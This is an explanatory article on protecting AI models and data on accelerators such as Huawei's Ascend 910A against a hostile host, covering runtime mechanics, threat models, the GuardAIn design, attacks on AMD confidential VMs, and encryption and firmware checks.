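# Trusted execution of AI operators on accelerators with a hostile host

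## How a host runs AI operators on an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Neural processing units (NPUs), such as Huawei's Ascend chips, are designed only for AI. Both depend on a host, an ordinary server whose software loads the model and its inputs into the accelerator's memory, submits the computations, and collects the results. That software includes the operating system, the hypervisor (which runs virtual machines), the device driver, and the AI runtime, a library that connects frameworks such as PyTorch to the driver.

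In a public cloud, this arrangement involves parties who have little reason to trust one another. A model provider owns the model, which may have been very expensive to train. A data provider sends the inputs, which may contain medical details or business secrets. The cloud provider owns the machine and controls the host. Trusted execution on accelerators aims to run the model on the data without letting a hostile host read or alter either. GuardAIn, a 2025 design for Huawei's Ascend 910A that Dhar, Thorens and colleagues describe in *GUARDAIN*, goes further than most because its designers trust nothing on the host and rely on the accelerator alone. Many of the attacks open to a hostile host misuse ordinary host operations, so it helps to know how those operations work.

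### The hardware and the software above it

The Ascend 910A connects to its host through PCIe, the standard bus for expansion cards, and has 32 GB of its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its 32 AI Cores do the matrix arithmetic. Its four AI CPUs, which are general-purpose Arm cores, run tasks that suit an ordinary processor, including encryption in GuardAIn. A task scheduler, built partly as a dedicated circuit and partly in firmware (the accelerator's built-in software), assigns work to both. A control CPU runs the firmware and manages the PCIe link.

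On the host, PyTorch calls pass through an adapter to Huawei's runtime, and from there to the driver, a set of Linux kernel modules. Nearly everything goes through the runtime, including memory allocation, model loading, operator calls, synchronisation and data movement. *FlexNPU* (2026), a system for sharing Ascend NPUs between language-model workloads, intercepts calls at this layer, so it can observe and control what the NPU runs without any change to the model, the framework or the driver. It does this to improve scheduling, but an attacker could exploit the same position.

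### One multiplication, three tasks

An operator, which vendors often call a kernel, is one computation in a model, such as a matrix multiplication, together with the binary code that performs it. Dhar and colleagues follow one operator through a few lines of PyTorch that create two matrices, M1 and M2, move them to the NPU, multiply them, and move the result, M3, back to the CPU.

Before anything runs, the runtime on the host reserves space for five things in the accelerator's memory:

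| Address | What lies there |
| --- | --- |
| 0x20 | Binary code of the matrix multiplication operator |
| 0xa0 | Workspace |
| 0xf1 | M1 |
| 0xf3 | M2 |
| 0xf5 | M3, once the operator has computed it |

These hexadecimal addresses are toy values; real matrices would need far more than two bytes each. The workspace is scratch memory where the operator keeps intermediate values while it runs, and the host allocates it too. In the sample code from Huawei's *Building a Model Running Instance Based on the Capture Mode*, the host program calls a library function to get the workspace size for an addition, then reserves that amount on the device.

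The runtime then creates three tasks. A task is an entry that tells the accelerator which operator or memory copy to run, and on which addresses:

1. Copy M1 and M2 from host memory to 0xf1 and 0xf3.
2. Run the matrix multiplication: code at 0x20, arguments at 0xf1, workspace at 0xa0.
3. Copy the result from 0xf5 to host memory.

Task 2 contains only addresses, not code or matrices. Its PC_START field holds 0x20, the address where the core begins executing when the task starts. The field is named after the program counter, the register that holds the address of a processor's next instruction. If PC_START pointed to another operator's binary, the core would run that operator on M1 and M2 instead. This is one reason GuardAIn includes task attestation, which checks that the tasks about to run are the approved ones in the approved order. For this check, Dhar and colleagues give each of the three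 tasks a binary, including the copies, so the sequence of start addresses becomes 0x10, 0x20, 0x30.

The accelerator also needs the operator's code. According to Huawei's *Programming Model*, when the host submits an operator directly, the runtime loads the binary onto the device only the first time, and later tasks reuse that copy. A task's behavior therefore depends on the address in the task and the bytes at that address, both of which the host supplies.

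### Queue, launch and completion

The runtime uses Huawei's loadModel call to place its tasks in the task buffer, a reserved area of accelerator memory that works as a queue. The task scheduler starts reading the buffer only when a separate command, executeModel, arrives. It takes the first task, submits it to an AI Core or an AI CPU, waits for it to finish, moves the entry to a completion queue, and repeats this until the buffer is empty. The completion queue records whether each operator succeeded or failed, and the runtime reads it to follow progress. In the example, the scheduler copies the matrices in, starts the multiplication, and copies M3 out after it finishes, because the tasks are queued in that order.

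A real model has many such queues. Huawei's *Stream Concept* defines a stream as a queue of tasks that the host delivers and the device executes. Tasks within one stream run in order, while tasks in different streams can run in parallel if the hardware has room. The host sets each stream's priority. It submits tasks asynchronously, so a submission call returns immediately, and the host has to make another call that waits if it wants to be sure a result is ready.

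PyTorch can run operators on the accelerator in two modes. In eager mode, the host submits each operation as soon as the program reaches it, and the accelerator runs it on arrival. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of GuardAIn, describes the command for this, compileAndExecute, which turns a single operation into a small graph and runs it. In graph mode, the host first compiles the whole model into a graph of dependent tasks, sends them all, and launches them with one command. Eager mode is convenient for debugging, but the host does some work for every operation, and Huawei describes that overhead as a growing bottleneck.

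This difference also matters for security. In graph mode, a checker can inspect the complete list of tasks in accelerator memory before any of them runs, whereas in eager mode it can inspect only one operation at a time.

A task in an ordinary stream leaves the queue once it has run. In a persistent stream, as Huawei's *Persistent Stream* explains, it stays until the host destroys the stream, and the host can run it again without resubmitting it. The sample code in Huawei's capture-mode guide submits a copy in, an addition and a copy out once, then runs the set eight times with one short launch call each time. Capture mode, which Huawei offers for trial use only, also lets the host update stored tasks and their parameters after capture, for example when an input changes. A task list that was correct on the first run may therefore differ on the second.

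### DMA and the SMMU

The copies in tasks 1 and 3 use direct memory access (DMA), in which a copy engine rather than the CPU moves data between host and accelerator memory. The runtime builds a descriptor with the source and destination addresses and submits it as a task, which the copy engine carries out.

The addresses need translating. A program on the CPU uses virtual addresses, which the processor converts to physical locations through its page tables. A device on the bus cannot use those directly. Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, in *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, the Linux kernel's manual for driver writers, describe the usual procedure:

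1. The driver allocates a buffer in host memory.
2. It asks the kernel to map the buffer for a particular device, and receives a DMA address in return.
3. It gives that address to the device, which reads or writes there.
4. When the transfer ends, the driver removes the mapping.

The driver also states a direction: to the device, from the device, or both.

On many machines, an IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which Arm calls an SMMU, does the translation in step 3. According to Arm's *Learn the Architecture* (2023), it translates the addresses a device uses, blocks accesses that the tables do not permit, and can isolate devices by applying different tables to them. An IOMMU in the host mainly limits what a device can do to host memory. It does not protect against the host, because the host's operating system programs it.

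The Ascend 910A also has SMMUs on the accelerator side, and every PCIe transfer between host and accelerator passes through one. If that SMMU's tables have no entry for a region of HBM, the host cannot reach that region by DMA. GuardAIn locks memory by removing the host's mapping before any decryption and restoring it later. In ordinary operation the mappings stay in place, so the host can read M1, M2, M3 and the operator's binary at any time.

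### Control registers

DMA moves bulk data. To send short commands, the host writes to the accelerator's control registers, small storage cells whose contents control the hardware. Each register has a memory address on the bus, so a driver can read or set it with an ordinary load or store instruction. This is called memory-mapped I/O (MMIO).

*Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) reconstructs what happens when a program calls CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. The driver writes the commands into a buffer and adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to a queue. It then writes an identifier to one register, the doorbell. That write makes the GPU fetch the entry, then the commands, and pass the commands to its compute and copy engines. To learn when a batch has finished, the driver ends it with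 a command that makes the GPU write a chosen value to a chosen address once the earlier commands have completed.

The researchers changed the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver so that each doorbell write landed in a substitute page of ordinary memory and paused the program. During the pause they read every waiting command, then forwarded the write to the real register, and the GPU continued as usual. They did this to study performance, but a hostile operating system has the same access on a GPU without further protection, and could also edit the commands during the pause.

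Some small accelerators have no queue. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) uses a matrix-multiplication engine on the same chip as the CPU. Each job takes 12 register writes: six for the addresses of the input, the weights and the output, three for the matrix sizes, two for control settings, and a final one for the start bit. Each write travels over the bus separately. The engine cannot check whether all 12 belong to the same job, and it runs whatever its registers hold when the start bit arrives.

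### Separate memory, shared memory, shared addresses

The 910A is a discrete accelerator with its own memory, which data must cross PCIe to reach. Phones and many embedded chips have integrated accelerators, which share memory with the CPU. An integrated accelerator can in principle read M1 where the CPU left it, so tasks 1 and 3 become smaller or unnecessary.

Dhar and colleagues regard integrated accelerators as simpler to protect because they involve neither PCIe traffic nor a second memory. However, protecting an integrated accelerator tends to depend on a trusted component on the CPU, because the accelerator uses memory that the CPU's operating system normally manages, whereas a discrete accelerator can block the host from its own memory. StrongBox, a scheme for Arm GPUs, relies on a small security monitor on the CPU.

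With shared virtual addressing, the processor and the device use the same virtual addresses even if their memories are separate, so a pointer means the same thing to both. The Linux kernel documentation's *Shared Virtual Addressing (SVA) with ENQCMD* describes a version in which the operating system gives each process a 20-bit identifier. The device attaches this identifier to its requests, and the IOMMU uses it to find the process's page tables. On the Ascend 910A, the accelerator's memory appears as an 8-terabyte range inside the host's 256-terabyte virtual address space.

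This is convenient for programmers, but it is a security risk because the runtime on the host creates and manages the NPU's page table. A hostile host can try to give two things the same address, for example by placing the output buffer on top of the model. Dhar and colleagues explain that GuardAIn serves only one tenant at a time because separating several would require moving page-table management from the host to the accelerator.

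### Five security terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-enforced area that stays protected even when the software around it is hostile. On a CPU, a TEE may hold a single program or a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential VM, and the hypervisor cannot read or alter its memory. An accelerator can also have a TEE. *BOLT* (2025) describes one in which a hardware firewall routes all register and DMA traffic through secure interfaces.

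Authenticated encryption hides data and lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender encrypts the data with a secret key and attaches a tag, and the receiver rejects the message if the tag does not match it. GuardAIn uses AES-GCM, a common cipher of this type.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only a key holder can compute and that no longer matches if anyone changes the message. It does not hide the message, and an old message with its MAC still passes verification unless the receiver checks for freshness. In GuardAIn, each operator binary carries a 16-byte MAC.

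Attestation is signed evidence of which hardware and firmware are running. Usually, a remote user sends a fresh challenge, and the accelerator returns a signed report containing the challenge, a hash of its firmware and a unique device identity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes Intel's and AMD's Trusted I/O designs, in which a device must pass such a check before it can use DMA on a confidential VM's private memory.

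The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. In GuardAIn, it consists of the NPU and its firmware. In NVIDIA's confidential computing on the H100 GPU, it also includes a confidential VM on the host, with the operating system and driver inside it, so a flaw in any of those can undo the protection.

### What the host decides

Huawei's *Heterogeneous Parallelism Programming Model* assigns the host the management of memory, devices and streams, and leaves the device to execute operators. In ordinary operation the host therefore decides:

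- which accelerator to use, and when to initialise or reset it;
- which operator binaries, weights and inputs to load;
- where the binaries, inputs, results and workspace lie in accelerator memory;
- how virtual addresses map to that memory, and which regions to open to DMA;
- what each task contains, including its PC_START value and the addresses of its arguments;
- the order of tasks within a stream, and the priority of one stream over another;
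- when to launch, how many times to run the same tasks, and whether to change them in between;
- which regions to copy back to host memory, and when;
- whether to use the debugging tools, which can inspect accelerator memory and time the operators.

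## What the host is assumed to control and what is trusted

A hostile host can use each of those choices to attack. The attacker may be the cloud provider, a dishonest administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system, and designers of protected accelerators rarely distinguish between them. They define an attacker model, or threat model, which lists what the attacker can do and which parts it cannot touch. A security claim holds only under that model.

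The attacker may want to steal the model, steal the data, or falsify the result, and these goals can overlap. A model provider may include operators that add noise to the input or limit the number of queries, to keep users from reconstructing the model from its answers. Dhar and colleagues rely on task attestation to make sure these operators run. Without it, a host could falsify the computation by dropping them, in order to steal the model.

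### What a hostile host can do

Read together, the threat models for GuardAIn, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and WADJET give the host nine powers:

| Power | How a hostile host could use it | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read and write host memory | Copy or change weights, operator code and inputs on their way to the accelerator, and results on their way back | All three |
| Map and remap accelerator memory | Place the output buffer on top of the weights, so that the result carries them out | Steal the model |
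| Issue DMA | Read or overwrite plaintext in accelerator memory | All three |
| Write control registers | Point the accelerator to different page tables, or start or stop a task early | All three |
| Submit, drop, reorder or resend tasks | Add a task that copies weights into the output, skip a layer, or run an old job again | All three |
| Interrupt or reset the accelerator | Upset the order of the protective steps, so that plaintext appears while the host still has access | Steal the model or the data |
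| Load firmware | Install an old or altered version that lacks the protections | All three |
| Use debug tools | Inspect accelerator memory, or time the operators | Steal the model or the data |
| Tap the bus | Record or alter traffic between the CPU and the accelerator | All three |

GuardAIn's accelerator encrypts each result for the data provider, so if a remapping attack puts weights in the output buffer, the data provider can read them but the host cannot. The host can therefore obtain the weights this way only if it works with a data provider or if the cloud provider signs up as its own customer.

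Firmware matters most in designs that rely on the accelerator alone, because firmware locks memory and checks tasks. A host that could replace it would not need any other attack, so the accelerator must refuse unsigned firmware and report the firmware version to the model and data providers.

An attacker who owns the machine can do more than control its software. The threat model in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* includes an attacker who changes GPU settings through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. The attacker can also move a GPU from one confidential VM to another, detach and reattach it, or pull it out of its slot.

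A host can also return false values to trusted code, which security researchers call an Iago attack. Trusted code often has to get values from untrusted software, such as the address of a page table, and a false address can lead it to protect the wrong region.

### Attacks before, during and after the computation

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *SoK*, sort such attacks by target and by timing. Their survey, which they presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, covers 51 designs for GPUs, NPUs, FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure) and other accelerators. They separate attacks on the task, on the environment in which it runs, and on authenticity, meaning whether the task and the accelerator are the ones the user intended. Each can happen while the task is in host memory, which covers preparation and the return of results, or while it is on the accelerator:

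| Target | Task in host memory | Task on the accelerator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | The operating system or hypervisor reads or changes inputs, code, results or buffer addresses | The host reaches into accelerator memory, or another task on the same accelerator spies on this one |
| Environment | Compromised driver software runs tasks in the wrong order or maps memory wrongly, or the host supplies false values | The host writes control registers to start or stop a task, or to switch page tables |
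| Authenticity | The host supplies a different model or different data | The host sends the task to an unexpected or emulated device |

The full scheme has 16 kinds of attack, six in the left column and ten in the right. The table omits the five that need physical access to the machine.

Encryption addresses much of the left-hand column, because a host that holds only ciphertext cannot read the data, and any change it makes will fail a MAC check. The right-hand column is harder because an accelerator has to compute on plaintext. Wang and colleagues consider direct host access difficult on accelerators with their own memory, but the Ascend 910A's ordinary DMA mappings show that separate memory alone does not prevent it.

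Attacks on authenticity depend on whether the accelerator can prove its identity. Of the 44 accelerators that the surveyed designs use, 34 have no attestation. Wang and colleagues found complete attestation only from Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA. Users of the other devices have no direct way to tell a real accelerator from a program that imitates one.

### GuardAIn's three parties and its exclusions

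Confidential computing in the cloud usually has two sides, a user and an untrusted cloud provider. Dhar and colleagues have three, none of which trusts the others:

- **The cloud provider** controls the network as well as the host, and the designers treat everything it runs as hostile except the NPUs that run the model.
- **The model provider** may have trained the model from scratch, or fine-tuned an open model on private data, and wants to keep the operator code secret as well as the weights. When a cloud company sells access to its own model, it is both cloud provider and model provider.
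- **The data provider** may also own the model, in which case the NPU needs only one encryption key for both.

The third party makes possible attacks that a two-party design can ignore. A dishonest model provider could write an operator that copies the user's input into the output and try to collect it later. A dishonest data provider could try to get weights copied into its own results. Dhar and colleagues compare GuardAIn with 13 earlier systems and credit only one, a design for Graphcore's accelerators, with handling both kinds of provider. They mark Apple's Private Cloud Compute as unknown.

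The NPU, the one trusted component, has an on-chip hardware security module holding a key that Huawei writes during manufacture and that nobody can extract. Owners who trust nothing on the host must therefore still trust the manufacturer, the firmware it signs, and their own computers. The data provider's browser, for example, holds its key. The design also assumes that the cloud provider has a public-key infrastructure, a system of certificates that lets the owners check whose key they are dealing with. The least trusted party is an awkward choice for this job unless the certificates lead back to the manufacturer.

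GuardAIn does not try to prevent:

- denial of service, where the host delays the work or refuses to run it;
- side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or similar traces;
- model stealing, where a user reconstructs the model by sending it many queries;
- membership inference, where a user works out from the answers whether some record was in the training data;
- leaks from bugs in the model provider's own operators.

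Threat models commonly exclude denial of service, since whoever controls the power switch can stop the machine. Wang and colleagues report that most designers treat availability as a separate problem. AvaGPU, for Arm GPUs, is one of the few exceptions. The other exclusions are more serious. Keeping a model confidential does little for its owner if customers can copy it through its answers, and the NPU cannot distinguish these customers from honest ones. Dhar and colleagues also analyze security only informally, arguing through each attack in prose without offering a proof.

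### Where NVIDIA and WADJET draw the line

NVIDIA's threat model gives the attacker about as much control of the machine as GuardAIn's does, including the boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and physical access. Unlike GuardAIn, NVIDIA trusts a confidential VM, an area on the host that the attacker should not be able to enter. The VM holds the user's program, the CUDA libraries and the GPU driver, has full authority to configure the GPU, and encrypts everything it sends over PCIe.

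El-Hadedy's WADJET treats the software that drives the accelerator as its legitimate operator, entitled to use the bus, and checks only whether each job was approved and whether that approval is still unused. The threat model includes driver bugs and faulty updates as well as attacks. A separate board, the authority, seals each approved job, and a gate in FPGA logic checks the whole job before any of it reaches the accelerator. WADJET does not protect the data those jobs work on, so a hostile host can leave an approved job alone and change the numbers at the address it points to.

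| | GuardAIn | NVIDIA H100 | WADJET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | Everything the cloud provider runs except the NPU; model and data providers towards each other | Boot firmware, host operating system, hypervisor, peripherals, people with access to the machine | All software outside the processor's secure area, once the system has started |
| Trusted on the host side | Nothing | CPU hardware and firmware; the confidential VM with its operating system and driver | Boot software that loads the key; control of the FPGA's reset, clock and configuration |
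| Trusted elsewhere | NPU and its firmware | GPU and its firmware | The gate; the authority's board |
| Protected | Weights, operator code, inputs, results, order of tasks | Code and data in the confidential VM, on the bus and on the GPU | Which jobs start, complete and at most once each |
| Excluded | Denial of service, side channels, attacks through queries | Denial of service, opening the chip to probe it | Data in memory, physical attacks, side channels, induced faults, denial of service |

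WADJET has few trusted parts, but untrusted software must never be able to reset or reconfigure the FPGA, because a reset clears the gate's key and its memory of past jobs. El-Hadedy states this as a requirement on the platform, and the gate cannot enforce it.

### The case for a trusted CPU

Of the 51 designs in the survey, 42 rely on a CPU trusted execution environment (TEE). In 19 of these, the CPU TEE protects the user's workload but not the driver, and in the other 23 it protects both. Graviton, a 2018 GPU design, leaves the driver outside the TEE. The application keeps its key in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area for a single program, and a modified GPU checks the commands. NVIDIA instead puts the driver inside the CPU TEE.

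The survey lists nine designs that do without a CPU TEE, while Dhar and colleagues name only two predecessors that trust the device alone, because the survey uses a looser criterion. Five of the nine, including Plutus and SeDA, have an encryption engine and a controller but no attestation, so a remote user could not confirm that the protection is there. The other four are GuardAIn, HETEE and the two that Dhar and colleagues name, ShEF and Graphcore's design. HETEE puts a security controller on the bus between host and accelerator. ShEF runs on FPGAs. Graphcore's design needs hardware changes and a special compiler that prepares the encrypted program in advance, which rules out interactive work.

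A trusted area on the host makes secure communication with the accelerator easier, as Dhar and colleagues grant even though they argue against having one. It also protects the work around the accelerator, such as splitting text into tokens. In GuardAIn, the data provider's browser has to split the text instead, and it encrypts the tokens. The NPU then returns encrypted scores for the possible outputs. The host cannot read these scores, so it cannot pick the next word. With NVIDIA's approach, ordinary programs run unmodified inside the confidential VM, and several customers can share a GPU. Wang and colleagues recommend CPU-side protection for cloud providers that buy accelerators rather than make them, because the providers can install and update it as software.

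The trusted code is large. NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver has 1.4 million lines, of which Wang and colleagues count only 9,612 that implement confidential computing. The whole driver runs inside the confidential VM, between a guest operating system and the closed-source CUDA libraries. A bug in any of this code could expose the model even if the CPU has no fault. AMD's GPU driver is larger still, at 5 million lines.

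Depending on the CPU also ties a design to particular processors, and 40 of the 51 designs support only one CPU architecture. It also involves the CPU maker. When Intel's confidential VMs work with an H100, an Intel service relays the GPU's attestation evidence, and Wang and colleagues warn that this could reveal to Intel which accelerators a customer uses and how they are configured.

### The 2026 attacks on AMD's confidential VMs

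The argument for a trusted CPU also assumes that a hostile hypervisor cannot get into the confidential VM. Researchers broke that assumption several times in 2026 for SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential VM technology, using software alone.

SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of the confidential VM and keeps a reverse map table that records who owns each 4 KB page. The hardware checks this table on every memory access. A small separate processor on the chip, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), sets up the table, carries out privileged operations and signs attestation reports. The PSP reaches main memory through Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. Three attacks from ETH Zurich interfere with the PSP's use of that network without attacking the encryption itself.

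The Fabricked attack begins at boot, when motherboard firmware configures part of the Infinity Fabric network. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious firmware could divert the PSP's writes so that the ownership table never received its proper contents, while the machine still reported that protection was on. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time on Zen 5 processors and that AMD issued patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

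In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde turned the PSP into a confused deputy, a privileged component that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. They had the hypervisor request a legitimate service on an address that the PSP treated as ordinary memory, but that led to a control component the hypervisor was not allowed to change. This let them switch off the check that keeps devices out of confidential memory. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5.

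Staleus is an attack that gives the PSP outdated data. The CPU's cores keep recent data in caches, and the PSP normally reads the newest copy. According to XCA's *Staleus* (2026), a page on work by Schlüter and Shinde, a hypervisor could change a setting so that the PSP ignored the caches. The PSP and the cores then read different contents at the same address, and the researchers used this mismatch to forge the confidential VM's security record. They confirmed the attack on Zen 4 and Zen 5.

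All three attacks let the researchers put a customer's VM into debug mode, in which the hypervisor can decrypt its memory. Fabricked and BreakFAST also let them forge attestation reports, so a user who checked the report before sending data would have seen nothing wrong. AMD acknowledged all three.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack on the network's routing, which sends the PSP's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reported in November that AMD had listed updated security firmware to address it, dated August, and planned to give server makers the remaining firmware in December. *SKYFALL* describes an attack with a different cause, which reads confidential data left in the CPU's caches. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the host can manipulate a register inside the confidential VM to make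 the VM run the attacker's code.

These attacks can threaten GPU workloads without touching the GPU. In NVIDIA's design, the driver in the confidential VM negotiates the secret from which all the session keys are derived. A hypervisor that can read the VM's memory would get the weights and inputs before the driver encrypts them, and probably the keys too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* studied the H100 on a machine with AMD Zen 4 processors and SEV-SNP enabled. BreakFAST and Staleus affect that combination unless it has been patched.

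It is less clear how far this counts against CPU TEEs in general. The attacks are on AMD, and Staleus does not apply to Intel's or Arm's confidential VMs, which have no comparable security processor. But the Fabricked researchers looked at Intel first and gave up because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, while AMD had published enough for them to work with. If a vendor's TEE has fewer known attacks, that may be partly because outsiders can see less of its design.

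The same caution applies to accelerators, because GuardAIn's control CPU, like AMD's PSP, is a small trusted processor that runs vendor-signed firmware inside a complicated chip. GuardAIn has one advantage in that its control CPU initialises the NPU's hardware itself, while AMD lets untrusted motherboard firmware configure part of the network on which the PSP depends. However, GuardAIn's host has a comparable influence, because its runtime creates and manages the NPU's page table. The NPU's memory manager is designed to reject harmful mappings, so the protection depends on that check being complete.

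### The cost of trusting only the accelerator

Without a trusted area on the host, the accelerator has to do that area's work. GuardAIn's firmware removes and restores memory mappings, checks the tasks, decrypts the model, encrypts the results and refuses debugging commands. Dhar and colleagues built this with about 2,000 lines of new code across the driver, firmware, runtime and PyTorch adapter, and without new hardware. That is far less than NVIDIA's 9,612 lines, but the count leaves out the existing firmware that the new code depends on, including a small Linux kernel on the control CPU. Only a company that can change and sign the firmware can build such a system, so Huawei could do it for the Ascend, but a cloud provider renting out another company's GPUs could not.

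GuardAIn allows only one customer per NPU, which Dhar and colleagues defend as a reasonable trade-off. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 16-bit precision needs 28.2 GB of the 910A's 32 GB, which leaves little to share, and a single tenant does not need to be isolated from others on the accelerator. Small models would waste most of the chip. Models too large for one NPU are a bigger problem, because the accelerators would have to encrypt traffic between them over links that carry 480 gigabits per second. Dhar and colleagues say this would require dedicated encryption hardware, which they leave out of the design.

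The host also learns the structure of the model. Its runtime builds the task list, so it needs the layers, their order, and the location where each operator's encrypted binary begins. It also reads the binaries' sizes. The model provider can replace descriptive names such as "te_relu_1_1" with random strings, but the number of layers, their order and the binaries' sizes remain visible, and an observer who knows the vendor's standard operators might recognise some by size alone. In NVIDIA's design, the runtime builds the task list inside the confidential VM, in memory that the hypervisor should not be able to read.

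Wang and colleagues argue that this exposure makes a CPU TEE unnecessary, because a driver can allocate memory and manage page tables without seeing the memory's contents, so designers can encrypt the contents and leave the rest visible. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the owner wants to hide. A company that has fine-tuned a published model on private data loses nothing, because only the weights are secret and the model's structure is already public, but one whose advantage lies in an unusual architecture would reveal much of it to the host.

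## Encryption, keys and firmware checks

GuardAIn gives the host only ciphertext to carry. The model provider and the data provider must therefore each share a secret unknown to the host with the NPU, even though the host relays every message between them and the NPU.

### From the fused key to K_M and K_D

Both secrets depend on the chip's root key, which sits in e-fuses, memory cells that accept data only once, inside the hardware security module. Dhar and colleagues build on it in four steps:

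1. When the NPU starts, its control CPU checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware image, and refuses to run an unsigned one. It also computes a hash of the firmware, known as a measurement. Engineers call this process measured boot.
2. For each session, the security module derives temporary keys from the root key and the firmware measurement.
3. The model provider and the NPU run an authenticated Diffie-Hellman key exchange and arrive at a shared key, K_M. During the exchange, the NPU sends its signed firmware version.
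4. The data provider does the same and arrives at a different key, K_D. The NPU stores both keys in the security module.

Diffie-Hellman lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. In its simplest form, both sides know a number g and do arithmetic modulo a large prime. The provider picks a secret number a and sends g^a. The NPU picks a secret number b and sends g^b. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, so both get g^(ab). The host sees g^a and g^b but cannot practically compute g^(ab) from them.

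A host that can alter messages could instead replace both halves with its own. It would then share one secret with the provider and another with the NPU, and could decrypt and re-encrypt everything sent between them. Authentication prevents this because the NPU proves that its half comes from a key traceable to the fused root key, which the host does not have.

The model provider encrypts the weights and each operator binary under K_M. Each binary grows by a 16-byte MAC plus some padding, so the model file's list of binary sizes must change for the host's runtime to find where each binary begins. The data provider's browser encrypts the user's tokens under K_D. The host then copies the encrypted weights, binaries and tokens to the NPU through PyTorch and the usual runtime, as it would copy plaintext.

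An encryption operator on the NPU's AI CPUs decrypts the model and data in place, so it needs no extra memory. After the last layer, the operator encrypts the output scores under K_D before the host can collect them. The operator is part of the signed firmware, so a model provider cannot substitute a version that leaks keys or skips the final encryption.

### A model that copies its input

Using two separate keys matters most when the model provider is the attacker. GuardAIn does not inspect what operators do, so an operator can copy the user's prompt into the output buffer. The NPU then encrypts the whole buffer under K_D. The model provider holds only K_M, so only the user can read the copied prompt.

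This also protects users when a cloud company sells access to its own model. The company controls the host and holds K_M, but it still cannot obtain K_D. The protection holds only if the NPU chooses the output key and no other memory that the operator can write to reaches the host in plaintext.

Training is harder to protect because it has to overwrite the weights, and GuardAIn does not stop operators from doing so. Dhar and colleagues argue that a model provider has no interest in corrupting its own model. This argument does not cover the case where the provider receives the trained weights back under K_M, because an operator could have written training examples into them.

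### Altered data and replayed data

AES-GCM takes a key, a message and an initialisation vector (IV), a number that the sender must use only once with that key. The cipher turns the key and IV into a stream of random-looking bits and XORs the stream with the message, which flips a message bit wherever the stream has a 1. It then computes a 16-byte tag from the resulting ciphertext, the key and the IV. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

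Without the tag, a host could change data that it cannot read. Flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker who knew where a weight was stored could flip its sign. The tag check detects this change, and a host that guesses a tag at random has a 1 in 2^128 chance of passing. An IV must not be reused with the same key because both messages would then be encrypted with the same keystream. XORing the two ciphertexts would cancel the keystream and leave the XOR of the two plaintexts.

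A valid tag does not show when the sender produced the message, so the host can store an encrypted message and deliver it again later. Wang and colleagues attribute this replay attack to a missing counter and list it separately from the tampering that a missing tag permits.

NVIDIA's H100 uses counters to detect replayed messages. Its copy engines, which move data between the confidential VM and protected GPU memory, do the encryption in hardware. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the GPU has eight logical copy engines with four keys each, one for each direction of transfer in user mode and in kernel mode. Several channels can share an engine and its keys, but each channel keeps its own IV for each direction and increments it after every message. If the host records the fifth message on a channel and delivers it in place of the sixth, the GPU checks the tag with the sixth IV,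 the tag does not match, and the transfer fails. Dropping or swapping messages causes the same mismatch.

These counters protect only the messages that the engines encrypt. In the same work, researchers from IBM and Ohio State University found that the queue between the driver and the GPU's control processor has encrypted commands but plaintext headers. The headers include the pointers that mark which entry to read or write next, and a host could alter these pointers to repeat or skip commands. Another GPU processor, SEC2, wipes memory after use. It can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signals it sends to report a finished wipe are unprotected, and the researchers judged that an attacker could tamper with them.

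Dhar and colleagues do not describe a counter to stop the host from replaying GuardAIn's data. New session keys make ciphertext from earlier sessions useless, but within a session the host could resubmit an old prompt or answer a new question with the encrypted result of an earlier one. The host would learn nothing, because it still could not decrypt the answer, but the user could receive a genuine answer to the wrong question. This looks easy to fix. AES-GCM already needs a fresh IV for every message, so the browser and the NPU could number their messages and reject any that arrive out of order. Replaying tasks is a separate problem, which task attestation has to handle.

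### Old and forged firmware

All of this relies on the accelerator's firmware, which holds the encryption code and decides when to use it.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes MOLE, an attack that replaces the firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs. The firmware runs on a small microcontroller inside the GPU that schedules tasks and manages memory. The ordinary operating system loads it from a file at start-up, and nothing checks its signature, so an attacker who controls the operating system can supply an altered version. The altered firmware copied protected data out at more than 40 MB per second and could change AI results without visible signs. StrongBox and similar designs for Arm GPUs protect the memory around the GPU but trust this microcontroller.

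Hasan's proposed defence uses the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The vendor ships each firmware image with a description that includes its version number and hash, and signs both. The monitor then:

1. checks the signature against a public key stored on the device;
2. compares the version number with the last one it accepted, and rejects an older one;
3. locks the memory holding the firmware, so that the operating system cannot alter it after the check;
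4. allows the microcontroller to start.

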